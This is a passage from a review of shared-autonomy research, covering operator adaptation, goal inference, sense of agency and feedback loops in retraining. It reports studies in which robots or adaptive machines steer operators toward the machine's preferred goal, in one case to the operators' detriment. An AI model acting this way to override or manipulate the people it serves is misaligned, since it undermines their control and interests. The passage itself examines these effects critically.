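In another test, language-model agents carried out the purchasing tasks themselves. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the full method cost 11% less on average than the version without sharing costs. This figure is very uncertain because savings varied widely among the ten sets of tasks, but it is close to the 9% the model predicted.

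In all these tests, the person's answers were right. Wang and colleagues assume this in the model, and the "person" in the language-model test was a script that returned the correct information. If 10% of answers were wrong and correcting each one added a penalty of 20, errors would add an average penalty of 2 per answer, four times the penalty for asking in the simulations. The software should then search more and ask less. If an operator mistook waiting robots for stuck ones, better scheduling would deliver the wrong answers sooner without correcting them.

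### Which human errors each design tolerates

| Design | Errors it tolerates | Errors it assumes away |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted options | Choices that the AI agent rates far below the best | Changes in how the operator chooses after the search for ε |
| Menu of the best length | Independent slips, if β is right | Habits and false beliefs |
| Advice | Short-sightedness and rejected proposals, if the acceptance rate is right | Accepting bad advice |
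| Learned alerts | Help that often fails in recognisable situations | Slow responses in training, and skills unlike those in the training data |
| Whittle index | Slow or unsuccessful rescues | Differences between operators, and changes over time |
| Coordinated questions | Being unavailable at random | Wrong answers and long absences |

These differences matter for the operator who keeps taking over robots at doors. An AI agent can leave a robot off the list of options if it has information that the robot is only waiting. A system that learns when to send alerts would stop sending them at doors if the records showed that robots moved on just as quickly without help. For the same reason, a waiting robot would have a Whittle index close to zero. A shorter menu or a request for confirmation would not stop these takeovers.

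## How operators change their behaviour under assistance

Most shared-autonomy systems model how an operator behaves without assistance and keep using that model once assistance begins. This assumes that people give the same inputs with assistance as without it, which Aronson and Short (2024) call the *stationarity assumption* in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. The assumption spares engineers from modelling an operator and software that adapt to each other.

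Suppose an operator pushes the joystick straight ahead, but the arm drifts right because the software has inferred that they want the cup on the right. The operator concludes that the arm pulls to the right and pushes slightly left to keep it going straight. Without assistance, that push would have meant that they wanted something on the left, so software that assumes stationarity will raise the probability of whatever is there. The assistance then changes, and the operator has to work out the arm's behaviour again.

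Operators also improve with practice. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people using a partly autonomous robotic hand took an average of 306 seconds in their first trial, 251 in their second and 235 in their third. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) represents this learning in simulated operators as a β that rises over time. Software that continues to use the β estimated from an operator's first attempts will give their later inputs too little weight.

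Imitating operators instead of assuming they are rational doesn't remove the problem. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) notes that imitation models trained on few recordings break down easily when assistance changes the situations the operator faces.

### People who steer the assistance

Aronson and Short tested whether people adapt deliberately. In a computer game, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into moving bubbles. They played for a minute without assistance, a minute in which the software supplied half of the motion, and a minute in which it did all the steering and used their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted. They popped more bubbles at each higher level of assistance, and described different strategies:

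| Strategy | No assistance | Half and half | Software steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the software's lead | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Pressing as little as possible | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The figures are numbers of participants, some of whom described more than one strategy. Participants' key presses changed direction most without assistance and least when the software steered, which fits their descriptions. Pressing keys at random is a sensible strategy if the ball reaches the bubbles anyway, but software that models the player as noisily rational will treat each press as evidence about the player's goal.

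In a second study, 30 people, mostly students, used a joystick to guide a robot arm onto one of two cups of sweets. The assistance pulled the arm towards three points around the cups, not towards the cups themselves. With control shared equally, participants succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts. Those who had done badly then got an easier version, with 80% control and a slower arm, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five best participants got only 20% control and still succeeded in half of their attempts.

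Some participants began by moving the joystick around to see how the arm responded. Others found places where the arm would hover by itself, and lowered it from there. Success rates rose slightly within each set of attempts (p < 0.03), but the study had no condition without the misdirected assistance, so the improvement may have come from ordinary practice with the joystick. The strategies people described are better evidence that they adapted deliberately. Both tasks were simple enough to learn in minutes, and people may adapt less well to a complicated system.

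### Why changing goals can take longer and longer

Javdani and colleagues assumed that an operator's goal never changes. To see what happens when it does, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, treat the assistance as a machine that the operator has to control. They take the logarithm of the Bayesian update for goals, which turns its multiplications into additions:

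ℓₜ(g) = ℓₜ₋₁(g) + log P(uₜ | g)

Here ℓₜ(g) is the logarithm of goal g's probability before rescaling, and uₜ is the operator's latest input. A system that adds up its inputs is an *integrator*, and under a steady input its total grows without limit. An operator who changes goals must therefore cancel all the evidence they gave for the old one, which takes effort proportional to the effort they had already put in.

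Suppose each push towards the cup adds 1 to the log-odds of the cup over the block, and each push towards the block subtracts 1. The software helps with the block once its probability passes 90% (log-odds below −2.2). From even odds, this takes three pushes towards the block. After 50 pushes towards the cup, it takes 53, and during most of them the software is still helping with the wrong object.

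Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old total by a number k, between 0 and 1, before adding each new input. This is the same idea as the forgetting factor that Ascencio Trejo and colleagues included but left switched off. With k = 0.9, the delay soon stops growing:

| Pushes towards the cup before the change | Pushes needed without forgetting | Pushes needed with k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
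| 10 | 13 | 8 |
| 50 | 53 | 9 |
| 100 | 103 | 9 |

When the evidence is weak, forgetting can prevent the software from ever reaching its threshold. If each push adds only 0.2, the log-odds can never exceed 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, a probability of 88%, however long the operator keeps pushing. Capping the probabilities also limits the delay. The 95% cap in the open-ended system by Fu and colleagues would limit it to six pushes in this example. Aronson and Short did not test the forgetting term with people.

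Forgetting also discards old evidence whether or not it is still relevant. A cook who chops vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew still needs them. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tracks several subsets of a cook's past actions and infers a change of goal only when none of them fits a known recipe. It then looks for past actions that could belong to the new recipe, starting with those common to many recipes. In simulations with 870 pairs of recipes, it settled on the new goal sooner than a Bayesian method that also allowed for changes. The simulated cooks changed their minds only once, though, and the only person to try the physical robot was one of the researchers.

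The delay can prevent users from switching goals if the joystick's function depends on the inferred goal. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes a system in which the joystick selects the goal while the software is uncertain, then adjusts the path once the software is confident. Simulated users who changed their minds late could no longer steer the arm to the other goal. Training the system to keep other goals within reach solved this in simulation.

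Aronson and Short's analysis also suggests why people dislike assistance that leaves them no direct control. In open space, such a system moves the arm to the average of the goals' positions, weighted by their probabilities. If the cup has a probability of 60% and the block 40%, the arm stops 40% of the way from the cup to the block. The operator can't see this resting point and can only shift it. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed through cruise control alone.

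### When the machine tries to change the operator's mind

A robot that has identified a better goal than the operator's could try to use the operator's willingness to adapt. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) models this willingness with a *bounded-memory* operator, who reacts only to the robot's last few actions. When the robot is clearly heading for a different goal, the operator switches to that goal with probability α, their *adaptability*, and otherwise insists on their own.

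The robot infers α from the operator's reactions. Suppose it first treats values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so the average is 0.5. If the operator clearly insists once, the average falls to 0.25, and if they insist again, it falls to 0.17.

The robot gets a reward of 11 for reaching the better goal and 10 for the other, and loses 0.32 for each step on which it openly disagrees with the operator. The extra reward for the better goal therefore offsets about three steps of disagreement. The robot keeps pushing for the better goal if the operator seems likely to switch, and otherwise gives way.

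In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick and a robot arm to clear two bottles off a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then designated the other one as better. The robot always went for the better bottle in one group, followed the person's preference in another, and used the adaptive method in the third. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went for the better bottle in their last trial. With the robot that followed their preference, only 2 of 17 ever changed bottles. The adaptive robot's average reward was higher than that of the robot that followed people's preferences (p = 0.001) and lower than that of the robot that always went for the better bottle (p < 0.001).

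People trusted the adaptive robot more than the inflexible one (p = 0.010), and not significantly less than the one that followed them. However, the researchers had warned the adaptive and following groups that the robot might not follow their inputs. They did not report warning the inflexible robot's group, and the lack of a warning could explain some of that group's lower trust.

The participants also had no evidence that the robot's bottle was better. The researchers had simply assigned it a higher reward. The study therefore measured how readily people go along with a robot, and they might go along with a mistaken one just as readily.

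A machine can even lead people to act against their own interests. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked 20 people to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or a finger. The bar's height also depended on a hidden action by the machine, which was always a fixed multiple of the person's. The machine tried pairs of slightly different multiples and moved towards the one that better served its own objective. Over repeated rounds, the outcome shifted to the machine's optimum, which was worse for the person, even though people responded almost optimally to each multiple. An engineer who inferred people's utility from their final actions without allowing for the machine's multiple would get it wrong, although the people had behaved rationally.

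### Better performance, less sense of agency

Operators may also resist assistance because they want to stay in control. The *sense of agency* is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) measured it in 24 people who guided a robot arm to objects with a joystick. The machine was given the goal and supplied between 0% and 100% of the arm's direction. The more it supplied, the shorter the arm's path tended to be and the less people felt that they were controlling the arm.

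Across all trials, a stronger sense of agency was associated with longer paths (r = 0.52). Most of this correlation is probably due to assistance affecting both, so it doesn't mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly. In some trials with a lot of assistance, the path was nearly ideal and the person still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

Participants then used a dial to set the machine's share of control. They kept it at or near 50% in 54% of trials and near 100% in only 20%. But the dial started at 50% and people did not move it in two thirds of trials, so this is weak evidence about how much assistance they wanted. Collier and colleagues also cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who were more satisfied on average with manual control than with full automation, though automation took much less effort.

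Who decides what a robot does may matter more than whether it acts by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rate four imagined household robots on a five-point scale. Compared with a robot the user steers, they estimated from a statistical model that ratings were about 0.9 points lower for an autonomous robot the user has taught, 1.9 lower for an autonomous robot the manufacturer has programmed, and 2.0 lower for a robot that a hired professional steers remotely. Operators might therefore accept automatic switching more easily if it follows their own scores, though nobody in the survey had used the robots.

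Designers can also make the software intervene less. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), the software takes over only when its action has a higher expected value than the person's for every possible goal. People playing Lunar Lander reported more autonomy with this system than with ordinary shared autonomy, and preferred it even to playing alone. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies a similar idea to a wheelchair that assists people near the start and the destination but doesn't correct their natural variations in steering elsewhere.

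### How valuing control can look irrational

Suppose an operator can drive a delivery robot by hand, for an expected task value of 8, or let the software drive it, for 10. The operator values being in control at another 3 points, so driving by hand is worth 11 in total. With a β of 1, they drive by hand 73% of the time.

If the software counts only task success, it scores driving by hand 2 points lower than letting the software drive. At any positive value of the rationality parameter β, it therefore predicts that the operator will drive by hand less than half the time. If the operator drives by hand at least half the time, the best fit it can find is β = 0, or random choice. If the software responds by taking more control, it removes something the operator values and gives them a reason to resist, which will look like further carelessness.

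Engineers could add a term for control to the utility function, such as the angle between the operator's command and the arm's actual movement, a measure that Collier and colleagues propose. If the operator commands forward, the software commands right and the two are weighted equally, the angle is 45°. Engineers would still need a way to set the weight on this term, and an operator may drive by hand because they distrust the software, not because they value control. Showing operators the software's record might help distinguish these motives, since good results should reduce distrust but not the wish to be in charge.

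### Retraining on choices that the software made

Adaptation is a particular problem for a scoring model that engineers want to keep up to date. Swamy and colleagues fitted their scoring model, φ̂, only to unassisted choices. If engineers also retrained it on logs of assisted choices, they would be treating the software's choices as the operator's.

Suppose φ̂ wrongly ranks robots waiting at doors above blocked ones. An operator choosing freely between one of each would take the blocked robot 73% of the time, which corresponds to scoring it 1 point higher. The software sends them to the robot at the door instead, and they override it only 20% of the time because overriding takes effort. They therefore end up at the door in 80% of logged cases, and a Luce model fitted to the log scores the robot at the door 1.4 points above the blocked one. If they can't override the software at all, they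 end up at the door in every logged case and the fitted gap grows without limit.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop and gives the example of a lender whose later data include only the loans its model approved. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), no such loop arises if the new training data don't depend on the model's decisions.

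Researchers have studied these loops mostly in recommender systems. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found in simulations that training recommenders on choices shaped by earlier recommendations made users behave more alike, without a corresponding gain in utility. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated repeated retraining using records of shopping and music listening. Each simulated person's choices became less varied over time with every recommender tested. But how often people followed the recommendations had little effect on this decline, so some of it may have come from the simulated people's built-in preference for popular items and their own past choices.

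The closest solution that researchers have analysed comes from medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of them fall ill, and a model refitted to the results underestimates their risk. The researchers propose refitting the model only to a *holdout set*, patients whose doctors don't see the score.

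Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, but if the set is too small, the new score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with a well-chosen set size the total cost needs to grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. For a population a thousand times larger, the total cost would be about a hundred times higher. They also warn that patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set.

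For a fleet, the equivalent would be recurring periods in which the operator chooses among a few robots without assistance. This is an inference from the medical case, and none of these studies tested it on learned scoring. The software should schedule the periods at random, because operators who control the timing may switch assistance off only when it is performing badly. Engineers should also fit φ̂ to these unassisted choices alone. In the door example, if they pooled assisted and unassisted choices, the model would rank the blocked robot first only if unassisted choices made up more than 56% of the log.

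Even these choices may reflect the operator's experience with the software. An operator whom the software has sent to robots at doors for months may have come to believe that robots there need help, and would then choose them unprompted. Engineers could check for this by keeping a record of the operator's choices from before assistance began and comparing them with the later ones.
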